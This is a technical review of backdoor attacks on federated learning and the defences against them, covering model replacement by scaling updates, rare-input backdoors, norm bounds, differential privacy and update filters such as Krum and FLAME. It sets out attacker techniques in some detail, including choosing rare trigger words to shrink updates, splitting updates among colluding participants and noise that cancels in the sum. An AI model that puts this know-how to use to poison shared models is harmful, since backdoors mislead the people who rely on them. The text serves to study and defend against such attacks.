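In the single-shot version of the attack, the server selects one compromised participant in one round. Immediately after that round, the shared model's backdoor accuracy was close to 100 per cent in both tasks, and its main-task accuracy was unaffected. The word predictor is wrong about most of the next words people write, but it completed the attacker's sentence with the chosen ending almost every time, because one fixed ending is much easier to learn than the varied text people write.

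A single update can also carry several backdoors. When the attacker trained on ten trigger sentences together, the shared model reached at least 90 per cent backdoor accuracy on each immediately after the attack, and main-task accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Training took longer, and the attacker had to send a larger update.

The attack also worked for a backdoor triggered by a pattern of pixels. This required much more correctly labelled data, 20,000 images, because with less the model tended to classify nearly everything as a bird. Data poisoning without scaling failed here. Its backdoor accuracy stayed at 10 per cent, the same as random guessing, since a tenth of the images show birds.

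Lycklama and colleagues later repeated the one-round attack independently on two tasks. One was recognising handwritten digits, with 3,383 participants and 30 per round, and the other was CIFAR-10, with 100 participants and 40 per round. In the fifth round, a single attacker planted a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 in the digit task and by 100 in the image task. The backdoor was meant to make the model read sevens as ones and label green cars as birds. These are common inputs, so the attack does not depend on an exotic trigger, at least in the round when it happens. They attribute this to averaging itself, because one large enough value can move an average by any amount. A norm bound, which is an upper limit on the size of each update, stopped the one-round attack in their tests.

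In *Curse or Redemption?*, scaling by 5 and by 10 raised backdoor accuracy only slightly and lowered the model's main-task accuracy. The paper describes scaling the weights of the local models, which may explain the loss. If the researchers multiplied the weights themselves and not their difference from the shared model, some loss of accuracy would follow, as in the example above where the value ended at 4.28. The attacks also worked well without scaling, so scaling had less to add. The result is still a reason not to assume that scaling never harms the main task. It did no harm in the two tasks of 2018, where the factor matched the averaging rule and the attacker trained X with care.

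### How long a backdoor from one round lasts

After a single attack, honest participants keep training the shared model, and each round can weaken the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this by inserting the backdoor "pasta from Astoria is delicious" at different points during 10,000 rounds of training the word predictor. Backdoors inserted in the very early rounds soon disappeared, while those inserted after about 1,000 rounds, when the model was converging, tended to last a long time.

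A backdoor inserted late in training lasts longer than one inserted early because of how updates are averaged. Early in training, all participants teach the model the same things, such as frequent words or basic shapes. Their updates point in similar directions, so the sum is large and overwrites the weights that encode the backdoor. Later updates reflect the peculiarities of each participant's data and mostly cancel, so their sum changes these weights little. This cancellation also makes the attacker's approximation accurate.

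When a backdoor's trigger consists of words, their rarity also matters. Participants change only the embeddings of words they use, so honest updates seldom change the embeddings that a rare trigger depends on.

The accuracy of the image backdoors was less steady. It dropped after the attack and then rose again without a further attack. This dip disappeared when the attacker started training with a much lower learning rate of 0.0001.

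These tests favoured the attacker, because honest participants held no correctly labelled examples of the target inputs. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues noted in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) that earlier work shared this assumption, and they dropped it in their own tests on handwritten characters. If other participants own striped cars and label them as cars, their training works against the backdoor. Lycklama and colleagues tested backdoors on common sevens and green cars, and an attacker who took part in every round kept backdoor accuracy above 95 per cent for the sevens and above 80 per cent for the cars. An attacker can therefore maintain a backdoor on familiar inputs, but taking part in every round is much more demanding than sending a single update.

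An attacker would therefore prefer to attack late in training, but the server decides who takes part in each round. The attacker could send ordinary updates until the shared model stops improving, and only then scale one up. An attacker who controls more devices is more likely to get that chance. In the training of Google's Japanese keyboard model, about 24 per cent of the available phones contributed at some point. If all phones were equally likely to take part, one compromised phone would have had about a one-in-four chance of contributing at least once, and the chance that at least one of 20 compromised phones contributed would have been more than 99 per cent.

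In a system that takes a plain average of 6,500 updates, an attacker would have to multiply its own update by 6,500 to replace the shared model. Differentially private training, which Google uses for its keyboard, limits the size of each update, which rules out such scaling.

### The comparison with data poisoning

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also let the attacker control a fixed share of all participants and measured the average backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. This test produced the earlier result for the image task, in which an attacker with 1 per cent of participants did as well as data poisoning with 20 per cent. Each round includes 10 of the 100 participants, so a single attacker takes part in one round out of ten on average. Twenty data poisoners supply two of the ten updates per round on average, so they can keep renewing the backdoor.

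In the word-prediction task, 8 of about 80,000 participants (0.01 per cent) were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50 per cent. The published figures for how many malicious participants data poisoning needs to reach the same accuracy are inconsistent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give 400 (0.5 per cent) in their introduction, but 2.5 per cent, which would be about 2,000, in their results section. The figure in an early version of the paper is 4,000. In the abstract of the version published in 2020, they claim only that model replacement "greatly outperforms" data poisoning.

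The advantage of model replacement is therefore between 50-fold and 500-fold. Only the lower end is safe to rely on, but even that is a large difference. Eight attackers among 83,293 participants, with 100 drawn at random per round, supply about one update every 100 rounds. They can average 50 per cent backdoor accuracy over that period only because one enlarged update takes effect at once and the backdoor then persists.

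### What the server can see in the sum

How much an enlarged update makes the sum stand out depends on the averaging rule. The figures in the next few paragraphs are calculated from that rule, not measured, and assume that the attacker's change before scaling, X − G(t), is as large as a typical honest update.

When model replacement succeeds, the shared model moves by X − G(t), the full length of one local update. With n = 100, η = 1 and m = 10, ten honest updates move it by at most a tenth of that length, reaching that limit only if they all point in exactly the same direction. A server that knew how large honest updates can be would therefore have proof, from the length of the step, that someone had cheated.

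With η = n/m, the shared model moves to the plain average of the local models. If all honest updates pointed the same way, their average would be as long as a single update, which is also the length of the attacker's step. The word-prediction task is close to this case, so the size of the sum alone can never prove an attack there.

However, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found by measurement that honest participants' updates are almost perpendicular to each other. The sum of m perpendicular updates of equal length is only √m times as long as one of them, just as walking one kilometre east and then one north takes you about 1.4 kilometres from the start. The table shows the consequences for both tasks, using the length of one honest update as the unit.

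| | Image task | Word prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per round | 10 | 100 |
| Honest sum, all in the same direction | 10 | 100 |
| Honest sum, all perpendicular | 3.2 | 10 |
| Attacker's enlarged update | 100 | 104 |

The sum of the updates under attack is about 30 times as long as in an ordinary late round for the image task, and about ten times as long for word prediction. A server that records the sum's length each round could notice the increase in both tasks.

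For such a check, the server would have to tighten the limit as training settles. Honest updates have more in common in early rounds, so their sum is longer, and a fixed limit that accepts these rounds would be too loose later, when an attack's effects last longest. But with a tighter limit, the server might reject an honest round in which several participants have similar new data.

The attacker can also make the update smaller. Scaling by a factor below n/η often suffices, and X may be closer to the shared model than a typical local model is. If X − G(t) were only a tenth as long as an honest update, the enlarged update in the word-prediction task would have a length of about 10, the same as the honest updates combined. The total would then have a length of about 14 instead of 10, which is unlikely to cause alarm.

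Whether such a small change can hold a backdoor depends on the backdoor. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3 after being scaled up by a factor of 80. Replacing "delicious" with the more common "amazing" reduced the length to 37.3, and replacing it with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Keeping "delicious" but changing the last word of the trigger from "is" to the much rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7. An attacker with some choice of wording can therefore make the update considerably smaller by pairing an unusual trigger with a common word.

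Several compromised participants in the same round can split the enlarged update between them. This would evade a check on individual updates, but the sum remains the same. To keep the sum small as well, the attackers have to spread the change over many rounds. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) presents CollaPois, an attack that suits this approach. The attacker trains one backdoored model in advance and gives it to a group of compromised participants, whose updates then pull the shared model towards it. Because these updates all pull towards the same model, they reinforce one another while honest participants' updates largely cancel out, so the attacker can move the shared model gradually.

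Since the sum does not identify the sender, a server that repeats a round with a suspiciously long sum loses all the honest work of that round, and the attacker remains in the pool. If the same participant attacks repeatedly in a small group with known members, the server could look for the attacker by comparing the lists of who took part. In the image set-up, the expected number of honest participants who appear in both of two suspicious rounds is 0.8, and for all of three rounds it is below 0.1, so a few such rounds would point to one participant. The comparison is not possible if the attacker strikes only once, because there is only one list, or if phones take part anonymously, because the lists contain no names.

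After a successful replacement, the server holds the attacker's model X almost unchanged, because the new shared model is X plus a small update from the honest participants. The server's operator can test this model freely but does not know which trigger to try.

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, describes model replacement as a standard component of later attacks. It also calls plain scaling naive against the many defences that now limit the size of updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already tested their attack against such a limit combined with added noise. A limit on each update applies to the enlarged update before it enters the sum, whereas a check on the sum can only reject the whole round.

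## Backdoors planted under a limit on update size

Model replacement depends on an enlarged update, so an obvious defence is to limit how large an update may be. The usual measure of size is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which gives an update's length if one pictures it as an arrow. Under a norm bound M, the server can discard every longer update, or it can shorten the update to length M without changing its direction. The second method, clipping, replaces an update Δ by

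Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M),

where ‖Δ‖ is the norm of Δ. If M is 5, an update of length 2 stays as it is, while the server divides an update of length 300 by 60. Sun and colleagues treat discarding and clipping as equivalent against an attacker who knows M, because such an attacker never sends anything longer. A compromised participant usually does know M, since honest participants need the number to keep their own updates within the limit.

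A server that uses secure aggregation cannot measure or clip a masked update, so participants would have to prove that they kept to the bound. Most experiments on the effect of a bound are run as if the server could enforce it.

### What a bound does to model replacement

In the image set-up with n = 100 and η = 1, an attacker needs a scaling factor of 100 to replace the shared model G(t) with its own model X. Suppose the attacker's change, X − G(t), has a norm of 3 and the bound is 5. The attacker can then scale the change by at most 5/3. The server multiplies the update by 1/100, so one round moves the shared model about 1.7 per cent of the way to X, compared with 1 per cent without scaling.

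More generally, if a compromised participants take part in the same round and all push towards X, they cover at most this share of the distance:

a·M·η / (n·‖X − G(t)‖).

The averaging rule matters as much as the bound. If the server takes the plain average of ten local models, η/n = 1/10, and the same update would cover 17 per cent of the distance.

Under this formula, an attacker still has two options. The first is to take part many times. In the example, each turn can move the shared model by 5/100 = 0.05 towards X, so if honest updates do not interfere, the attacker gets halfway after 30 turns and reaches X after 60. With unscaled updates, getting halfway took 69 turns. A bound close to the size of an honest update therefore removes most of the benefit of scaling.

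The attacker's other option is to find a backdoored model closer to the shared one. If X were 0.05 away, the attacker could scale the change by 100 without exceeding the bound, and one round would again be enough. How well a bound works therefore depends on how small a change can create the backdoor, and researchers who tested this reached opposite conclusions.

### Opposite results in 2019 and 2020

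Sun and colleagues used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with about 100 images per person and 30 participants per round. Their attacker wanted the model to read sevens by 30 particular writers as ones. It took part in every round and knew the limit on update norms. In most rounds, 90 per cent of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 suppressed the backdoor with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A limit of 5 did not suppress it, but helped when the server also added a small amount of random noise. The attack was weaker when the attacker controlled fewer than 1 per cent of participants. It was also weaker when it targeted the sevens of more writers, because honest participants then held more correctly labelled examples.

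*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated these tests and extended them to text. For digits, a bound of 5 with noise reduced backdoor accuracy to 16 per cent. Text backdoors were harder to remove. In word prediction on Reddit comments, a bound of 10 left three backdoors with accuracies of about 62, 60 and 70 per cent, and adding noise lowered the first two only to 57 and 55. In classifying tweets as positive or negative, a bound of 15 left backdoor accuracy at 43 per cent, and adding noise reduced it to about 35.

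In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) targeted inputs that honest participants hardly ever have in their data. One backdoor was meant to make a model read sevens from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as ones. Others were meant to make a model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, judge favourable tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos to be negative, or complete sentences about Athens with an unfavourable word. They call these edge-case backdoors, also known as rare-input backdoors.

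As in the earlier study, the digit task had 3,383 participants, 30 of whom took part in each round. Wang and colleagues tested defences on this task, the airline task and the tweet task, with an attacker who took part only once every ten rounds. Attackers who wrote their own updates and kept them within the permitted size got past every defence tested, including clipping. Even attackers who only poisoned their training data got past clipping, but some filters that discard outliers stopped them. Across the five tasks, 0.5 to 1 per cent of participants were enough to plant a backdoor.

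Wang and colleagues also gave honest participants some of the target inputs with correct labels. The backdoors weakened as the honest participants' share of these inputs grew, but they were still fairly strong when attackers and honest participants each held half. So this kind of backdoor doesn't require inputs that only the attacker has.

### Common and rare inputs in the same experiment

Lycklama and colleagues suspected that the two studies disagreed because their attacks targeted different kinds of input, so they tested both kinds, common and rare, under the same conditions. They used the digit task (3,383 participants, 30 per round) and the image task (100 participants, 40 per round) from their test of model replacement. The attacks on common inputs again aimed to have sevens classified as ones and green cars as birds. The attacks on rare inputs targeted European-style sevens and Southwest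 Airlines planes, both borrowed from Wang and colleagues.

The tests of the one-round attack on common inputs used fixed bounds on update size, 4 for digits and 5 for images. Three attacks designed to work within a bound all failed. The comparison of common with rare inputs used a bound that varied with the size of current updates.

| Attack | Common inputs | Rare inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no bound | Backdoor appears at once and almost vanishes within a few rounds | Backdoor appears at once and, for digits, lasts at least 200 rounds |
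| One round, with bound | Fails | Fails |
| Every round, with bound | Backdoor accuracy stays below 10 per cent | Backdoor accuracy reaches 50 per cent after 75 rounds for digits and 500 for images |

The results reconcile the two earlier studies. A limit on update size works against the persistent attacker and common inputs that Sun and colleagues studied, but not against the regularly returning attacker and rare inputs that Wang and colleagues studied. The limit stopped the one-round attack on both common and rare inputs.

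Lycklama and colleagues then made common inputs rare by adding a pattern of pixels to them. With the pattern, backdoor accuracy under the bound rose by more than 85 percentage points for digits and more than 25 for images. An attacker who can alter the input at the time of use can therefore make almost any picture rare. Test results for a backdoor triggered by an unaltered green car are also weak evidence about one triggered by a pixel pattern, even if both make the model label cars as birds.

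The bound has to suit the model. When one attacker took part in every round and the backdoor targeted common inputs, bounds of 1 for digits and 5 for images prevented the backdoor and barely reduced accuracy. Bounds of 10 for digits and 30 for images were too loose, while bounds of 0.1 and 1 forced honest participants to shrink their updates so much that training slowed down. Honest updates also get smaller as training settles, so a bound that fits the early rounds is too loose to restrain an attacker later. Lycklama and colleagues therefore recommend 1.5 times the median norm of the current updates, which in their tests ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 for digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 for images. Participants can report their own norms without proof, because the median remains reliable as long as fewer than half of them lie.

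Bagdasaryan and colleagues had rejected a median-based bound because it greatly reduced the accuracy of their word predictor. The two findings may differ partly because a bound at the median shortens half of all updates, while a bound at 1.5 times the median leaves many of those unchanged. They also concern different tasks, so the multiplier needs tuning for each model.

A limit on update size constrains each participant's update but not the combined effect of several. In experiments by Lycklama and colleagues, the success rate of a backdoor on common digits was close to zero with two attackers among the 30 participants in each round, but exceeded 50 per cent with eight. For images, it was low with two attackers among 40 participants and exceeded 50 per cent with 20. When attackers made up such large shares, manipulated updates did only moderately better than poisoned training data.

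*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) illustrates the same point with triggers that look natural, such as sunglasses on a face or a small blue cap above a stop sign. The attackers made up 10 to 20 per cent of participants and kept their updates close to the shared model. The backdoors worked under plain averaging and several robust aggregation rules, with little loss of main-task accuracy. With that many attackers, even a common trigger such as sunglasses can work.

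### Why rare inputs need only a small change

Wang and colleagues give a geometric reason why rare inputs suit an attacker. Consider one layer of a network with a weight matrix W, and let x be the list of signals that reaches the layer for a given input. The attacker wants new weights W′ that treat ordinary inputs exactly as before, so W′x_o = W·x_o for an ordinary input x_o. For a target input x_t, the layer should respond as if someone had added a small disturbance e that makes the intact model give the wrong answer, so W′x_t = W(x_t + e). Subtracting the first condition from the second gives

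(W′ − W)(x_t − x_o) = W·e, and therefore ‖W′ − W‖ ≥ ‖W·e‖ / ‖x_t − x_o‖.

The closer the target input is to an ordinary one, the more the weights have to change. If ‖W·e‖ is 1, a target at a distance of 0.5 from the nearest ordinary input requires a change of at least 2, while one at a distance of 10 may need only 0.1. A norm bound between 0.1 and 2 would stop only the first backdoor.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable W′ exists and that its distance from W is limited by the size of the disturbances that fool the intact model. Since most neural networks are easy to fool in this way, they conclude that backdoors are unavoidable until someone solves the problem of adversarial examples. However, the proof assumes that the signals for all examples, ordinary and target together, are linearly independent. That requires a layer with at least as many signals as there are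 examples, and CIFAR-10 alone has 50,000 training images. The theorem makes small backdoors plausible, but the experiments are better evidence that they can be planted in real models.

Geometry explains why the change can be small, and Lycklama and colleagues explain why the model accepts it. A model can handle rare kinds of example well only if it memorises them from the few participants who have them. Suppose one participant in a thousand writes sevens in the European style. The model must be able to learn this shape from their updates alone. An attacker who labels this shape as a 1 sends an update of the same kind and a similar size. No honest data contradict the false label, so the model learns it as it would learn the true one.

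A limit on update size tight enough to prevent this backdoor would also prevent the model from learning European sevens. Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used noise as a defence. More noise suppressed the airline backdoor, but it lowered accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes more than on ordinary images. Such a defence does the most harm to people with unusual data, whom federated learning is supposed to serve. The backdoor would harm the same people, so whoever runs the server has to decide which harm is worse for them.

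### Participant-level differential privacy

In participant-level differential privacy, the server clips each update to a bound S, averages the updates, and adds Gaussian noise to every entry of the average. Clipping limits how far one participant can shift the average, and the noise must be large enough to obscure a shift of that size.

The resulting guarantee compares two runs of the training, one with a given participant and one without. For every set A of possible final models,

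P(model in A, with the participant) ≤ e^ε · P(model in A, without the participant) + δ,

where ε and δ are small numbers that measure the privacy loss. The set A can be anything, including all models that complete a certain sentence with the attacker's word. Differential privacy therefore limits backdoors as well as leaks. If an outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the attacker and ε is 1, a single attacker can raise it to no more than about 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ.

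But the guarantee weakens quickly with the number of attackers, because each one multiplies the bound by e^ε. Five attackers could raise the same probability to about 15 per cent, and with seven the bound no longer rules anything out. Real attacks may fall well short of this bound, but the proof alone protects against a handful of compromised phones at best.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the method in 2018 on their word predictor, with 1,000 participants in a round. The attack remained effective if at least 50 participants (5 per cent) were compromised. It worked very well for some sentences and not at all for others. One test left out five of the ten trigger sentences because the backdoored models exceeded the bound of 15.

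The lengths they measured elsewhere allow a rough check of these figures, assuming the server took a plain average and the models were comparable. The update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3 when scaled up by a factor of 80, so its length before scaling was about 0.67. To replace the model when the server averages 1,000 updates, the attackers' updates must add up to 1,000 times that, or about 670. Fifty attackers would each have to contribute a length of 13.3, which is just within the bound of 15. With the rarer ending "palatable", each would have to contribute 22.4, which exceeds the bound. With the rarer trigger word "tastes" in place of "is", each would need only 6.7, so 23 attackers could do it within the bound. The threshold of 5 per cent therefore depends on the bound, the size of the round and the attacker's choice of words.

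Tighter limits on update size and stronger noise defeated the attack, but they also greatly reduced the word predictor's main-task accuracy. Noise was less effective than clipping. Even at ten times the noise level used in the clipping test, the attack reached a backdoor accuracy of 25 per cent.

The noise that Sun and colleagues added was much weaker than a useful privacy guarantee requires. They chose the amount by experiment to disrupt backdoors, and called the method "weak" differential privacy. Reports that differential privacy stops backdoors with little loss of accuracy refer to this weak version, which does not protect participants' data. In a stricter variant, participants add the noise themselves before sending their updates, so they don't have to trust the server. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* reports that on the digit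 task this variant reduced main-task accuracy to 62 per cent at ε = 3, compared with around 90 per cent under a norm bound.

If participants add their own noise, a malicious participant can also leave it out or replace it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Your Privacy My Cloak* under sample-level privacy, which hides whether a single training example was used, but not whether a whole participant took part. Attackers who added the prescribed noise weakened their own backdoor, but the noise also made their updates hard to tell from honest ones. Attackers who left it out had a strong backdoor, but filters could detect it more easily.

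Li and colleagues then combined the advantages of both in an attack named RING. The colluding participants add disturbances that hide each update and cancel out in the sum, much like the masks in secure aggregation. Across four image and text datasets, RING achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 90.3 per cent against six recent defences.

A server that uses secure aggregation cannot apply the filters, so the disguise makes no difference to it. Training with sample-level privacy limits each example's influence only if the device follows the training instructions, so it does not constrain a participant who writes the update directly. A defence against malicious participants needs an unavoidable bound on the whole update and noise that the participants do not control.

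### How long bounded backdoors last

When update size is limited, an attacker has to take part in many training rounds and may lose access before the model is deployed. The attack's lasting effect then depends on how much of the backdoor survives further training by honest participants. The backdoor's success rate during the attack is easier to measure, but it is a poor predictor of how much will survive.

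*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) reviews 19 studies of backdoors planted by several participants together. Twelve report no period in which only honest participants trained. Among the other seven, results vary by task. After 120 rounds with only honest participants, one attack that had used 14 compromised participants still had a backdoor accuracy of 99.5 per cent for handwritten digits, 79.5 per cent for CIFAR-10 images and 57.8 per cent for German traffic signs.

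A backdoor also tends to last longer when its trigger is rare in honest participants' data. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. They suggest that honest participants' images resemble green cars more closely, so training on those images overwrites the green-car backdoor. In word prediction, a backdoor that completed "like driving" with "Jeep" was among the weaker ones because people often write "like driving". Even so, it worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack with no limit on update size.

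Several attacks divide a trigger among participants, so that each trains on only one piece of the pattern. Earlier papers reported that dividing the trigger makes backdoors stronger and more lasting. Lian and colleagues separated its effect from that of the number of attackers in 875 training runs. Adding attackers increased backdoor accuracy in every run, with average gains of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the configuration. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed accuracy by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, and helped mainly when the pieces lay in the corners of the image. In one setting with scaled updates, a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of the accuracy that four attackers achieved. For pixel patterns and plain averaging, these results suggest that the total number of malicious updates matters more than whether the trigger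 is divided.

It is less clear how long a backdoor would last in a large language model that many participants fine-tune together. The early text experiments used small recurrent networks. The word predictor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues had 10 million parameters, most of them in word embeddings that honest participants seldom change if the words are rare. Fine-tuning often adjusts only a small set of added weights. Every participant's training changes these weights, so honest updates might overwrite a backdoor sooner. But a larger model also has more spare capacity to memorise a rare phrase. A norm bound limits how far one update can move any model, because the server averages the updates, but these older tests don't show how small or how durable a backdoor in a fine-tuned model would be.

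### How many compromised participants are realistic

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers have assumed far too many compromised participants, in some cases 25 per cent. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. The paper considers at most 0.01 per cent realistic for attackers who manipulate updates, since they must break into each device, and at most 0.1 per cent for those who only poison data.

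Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and disable their protections, rent a network of infected phones, or build one by compromising a popular app. The malicious program would then have to escape detection and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. A team with those skills and that access could make more money from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might reach a large share of the phones, but could probably also control the server.

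These ceilings come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices in a real system, but they still help in judging the laboratory results. Google trained its Japanese keyboard model using a pool of about 35.5 million available phones. Of these, 0.01% is 3,550 phones, which would cost about $89,000 to buy. In a round of 6,500 phones, they would supply 0.65 updates on average.

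In the digit task of Lycklama and colleagues, one attacker among the 30 participants in every round corresponds to 3.3 per cent of all participants. An attacker would need to control nearly 1.2 million phones to reach the same share of 35.5 million. For this reason, Lycklama and colleagues regard sustained attacks on rare inputs as a lesser concern in most large deployments. A norm bound prevents one-round attacks, which require only that the server select a compromised phone once.

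The share of 0.5 per cent in the tests by Wang and colleagues is five times the 0.1 per cent ceiling for poisoned data. That ceiling applies here because their backdoors often worked without manipulated updates. They also tested attackers who took part as rarely as once in 100 rounds, which is 0.1 per cent of all updates with ten participants per round. The backdoor still developed, though slowly, if training went on long enough. If the same is true with a limit on update size and thousands of participants per round, an attacker whom Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic could plant a rare-input backdoor.

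Their own experiments tested untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's accuracy in general, so they leave that question open. With plain averaging and 0.01 per cent of participants sending manipulated updates, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent. With robust aggregation, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point even when 1 per cent of participants sent manipulated updates, and a simple norm bound did as well as more elaborate rules. This is good evidence that a norm bound protects against untargeted attacks. But a backdoor triggered by rare inputs barely affects overall accuracy, so a model could do well on such a test and still contain one.

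Later papers question the assumption that an attacker must break into real devices. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates that a fake participant, which exists only in software, costs about $1, while a compromised one costs about $100. In a simulated system with 3,400 honest participants, an attacker could add 850 fake ones, a fifth of the total, for $850. Their untargeted attack under a norm bound lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. *XFED* (2026) also describes emulators and virtual machines as a cheap way to create many participants, but notes that systems can limit this by verifying participants. Google's check that a phone and its software are genuine is one such safeguard. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that such safeguards work, so their ceilings do not apply to an open system that accepts anyone who runs the software.

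*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023) cites a test in which researchers added hundreds of extra devices to the real training of Google's keyboard. The paper presents this as proof that the threat is realistic. However, it attributes the test to industry actors who deploy such systems themselves, so the test shows what an operator or its employees could do and is weaker evidence about outsiders. A few hundred devices among tens of millions would also be only about 0.001% of the total.

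One compromised participant makes up a much larger share of a group of hospitals or banks than of a network of phones. If 50 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 2 per cent of the participants, so an attacker cannot hold a share as small as 0.01 per cent. All the hospitals usually take part in every round, which gives the attacker the repeated access that is hard to obtain among millions of phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless judge manipulated updates unlikely in such groups, because the members are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. If they are wrong about a single member, a norm bound will still stop that member from replacing the model in one round, but not from slowly teaching it a false answer for patients whom no other hospital sees.

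## Whether inspecting the updates would expose a backdoor

A norm bound stops model replacement, but it does not stop an attacker from slowly teaching the model a false answer on rare inputs. Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting the updates that carry such a backdoor, though inspecting them might not reveal it. The server can still enforce a norm bound, because participants can attach a zero-knowledge proof that they kept to it, as they do in RoFL, the system of Lycklama and colleagues. Secure aggregation therefore adds risk only from backdoors that get past the norm bound and that the server could have stopped by reading each update.

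### Three kinds of filter

Krum, a rule from 2017, relies on honest updates lying close together. The server assumes that up to f of the n updates in a round are malicious and gives each update Δ_i the score

score(i) = Σ ‖Δ_i − Δ_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Δ_j nearest to Δ_i.

Krum keeps the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. Suppose five participants send the single numbers 1, 3, 4, 8 and 40, and Krum is set to tolerate one malicious participant. Each update's score is then the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates. The scores are 13, 5, 10, 41 and 2,320, so the server picks 3, while a plain average would give 11.2. Multi-Krum, a milder version, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. Both versions need the distance between every pair of updates, which the server cannot calculate from a sum. Krum also turns one participant's model into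 the next shared model, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this exposes part of that participant's training data.

To compute the coordinate-wise median or the trimmed mean, the server sorts the participants' values separately for each entry of the update. The median is the middle value, 4 in the example. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values at each end and averages the rest, so dropping one at each end gives 5. The result can combine entries from many participants and need not match anyone's update. But the server can't sort the values without having each participant's individually.

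FLAME combines clustering, clipping and noise. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates, groups those that point in similar directions, and keeps only the group that contains the majority. It then clips the remaining updates to the median length, which limits the influence of any malicious update that got through, and adds enough noise to weaken any remaining backdoor. The server needs individual updates both to measure the angles and to clip.

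Other filters need additional information. With FLTrust, the server computes its own update from a small, clean dataset and gives less weight to updates that differ from it in direction. FoolsGold compares participants' updates over many rounds, so the server must know which updates came from the same participant. It gives less weight to participants whose updates are too similar, because colluding attackers share a goal while honest participants have different data.

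### Attackers who make no effort to hide

Lian and colleagues measured how many malicious updates each defence let through and what happened to the backdoor. Four of 100 participants were attackers, and the server drew ten participants at random in each of 200 rounds. The attackers trained on images with a pattern of small bars in one corner, and did not enlarge their updates or adapt them to the defence. The table gives the results as percentages for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and for CIFAR-10.

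| Images | Defence | Malicious updates let through | Backdoor accuracy | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Clipping and noise | 100 | 66.2 | 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Multi-Krum | 1.0 | 1.4 | 88.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FLAME | 19.1 | 1.7 | 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FLTrust | 20.4 | 2.7 | 87.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clipping and noise | 100 | 71.5 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Multi-Krum | 5.2 | 9.4 | 84.5 |
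| CIFAR-10 | FLAME | 21.8 | 27.7 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | FLTrust | 63.5 | 20.6 | 86.5 |

Clipping and noise is the closest to what a server could do without reading the updates, so the other rows show the benefit of inspection. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reduced backdoor accuracy from 71.5 to 9.4 per cent. On handwritten digits, clipping and noise had already reduced it to 0.4 per cent, so inspection could lower it very little further.

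A filter can prevent a reliable backdoor even if it misses some malicious updates. The four attackers sent about 80 updates in the 200 rounds. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum let about four of these updates into the average and FLAME about 17, too few to establish a reliable backdoor. Dividing the trigger among the attackers did not help them get past the filters. On CIFAR-10, all three filters let through a smaller share of updates trained on one piece of the trigger than of updates trained on the whole trigger.

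Larger groups of attackers are harder to filter out. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 20 participants, including six to ten attackers, and all 20 took part in every round. On Fashion-MNIST, Multi-Krum reduced the backdoor accuracy of an ordinary pixel trigger from 92.4 to 2.8 per cent with six attackers, and kept it to 10.5 per cent with ten. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum failed with only six attackers, leaving backdoor accuracy at 99.8 per cent. FoolsGold kept the same backdoor below 6 per cent even with ten attackers, as did AlignIns, a newer filter that examines the direction of each update and the signs of its largest entries.

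But FoolsGold made almost no difference in a test in *Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Two of ten participants trained on images with a small square trigger, and backdoor accuracy was 23.0 per cent with FoolsGold and 23.4 per cent without any defence. FoolsGold looks for groups of similar updates, and two attackers may not form a group that stands out. The models and training also differed between the tests, so the number of attackers may not fully explain the result.

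### Honest updates that the filters reject

Krum rejects honest updates by design. In a round with ten participants, it discards nine updates, even if nobody is attacking.

Newer filters can also reject many honest participants. Until the model begins to converge, Secure-CHG ranks participants by how well their updates have agreed with those of others and excludes the lowest quarter in each round, even if all of them are honest. Zhang and colleagues' filter, FedDAB, scores each update on two tests and rejects it if either score is at least one standard deviation from the median. If the scores followed a normal distribution, each test would reject about 32 per cent of participants in a round with no attack. The share would be smaller during an attack, because the attackers' extreme scores would increase the standard deviation.

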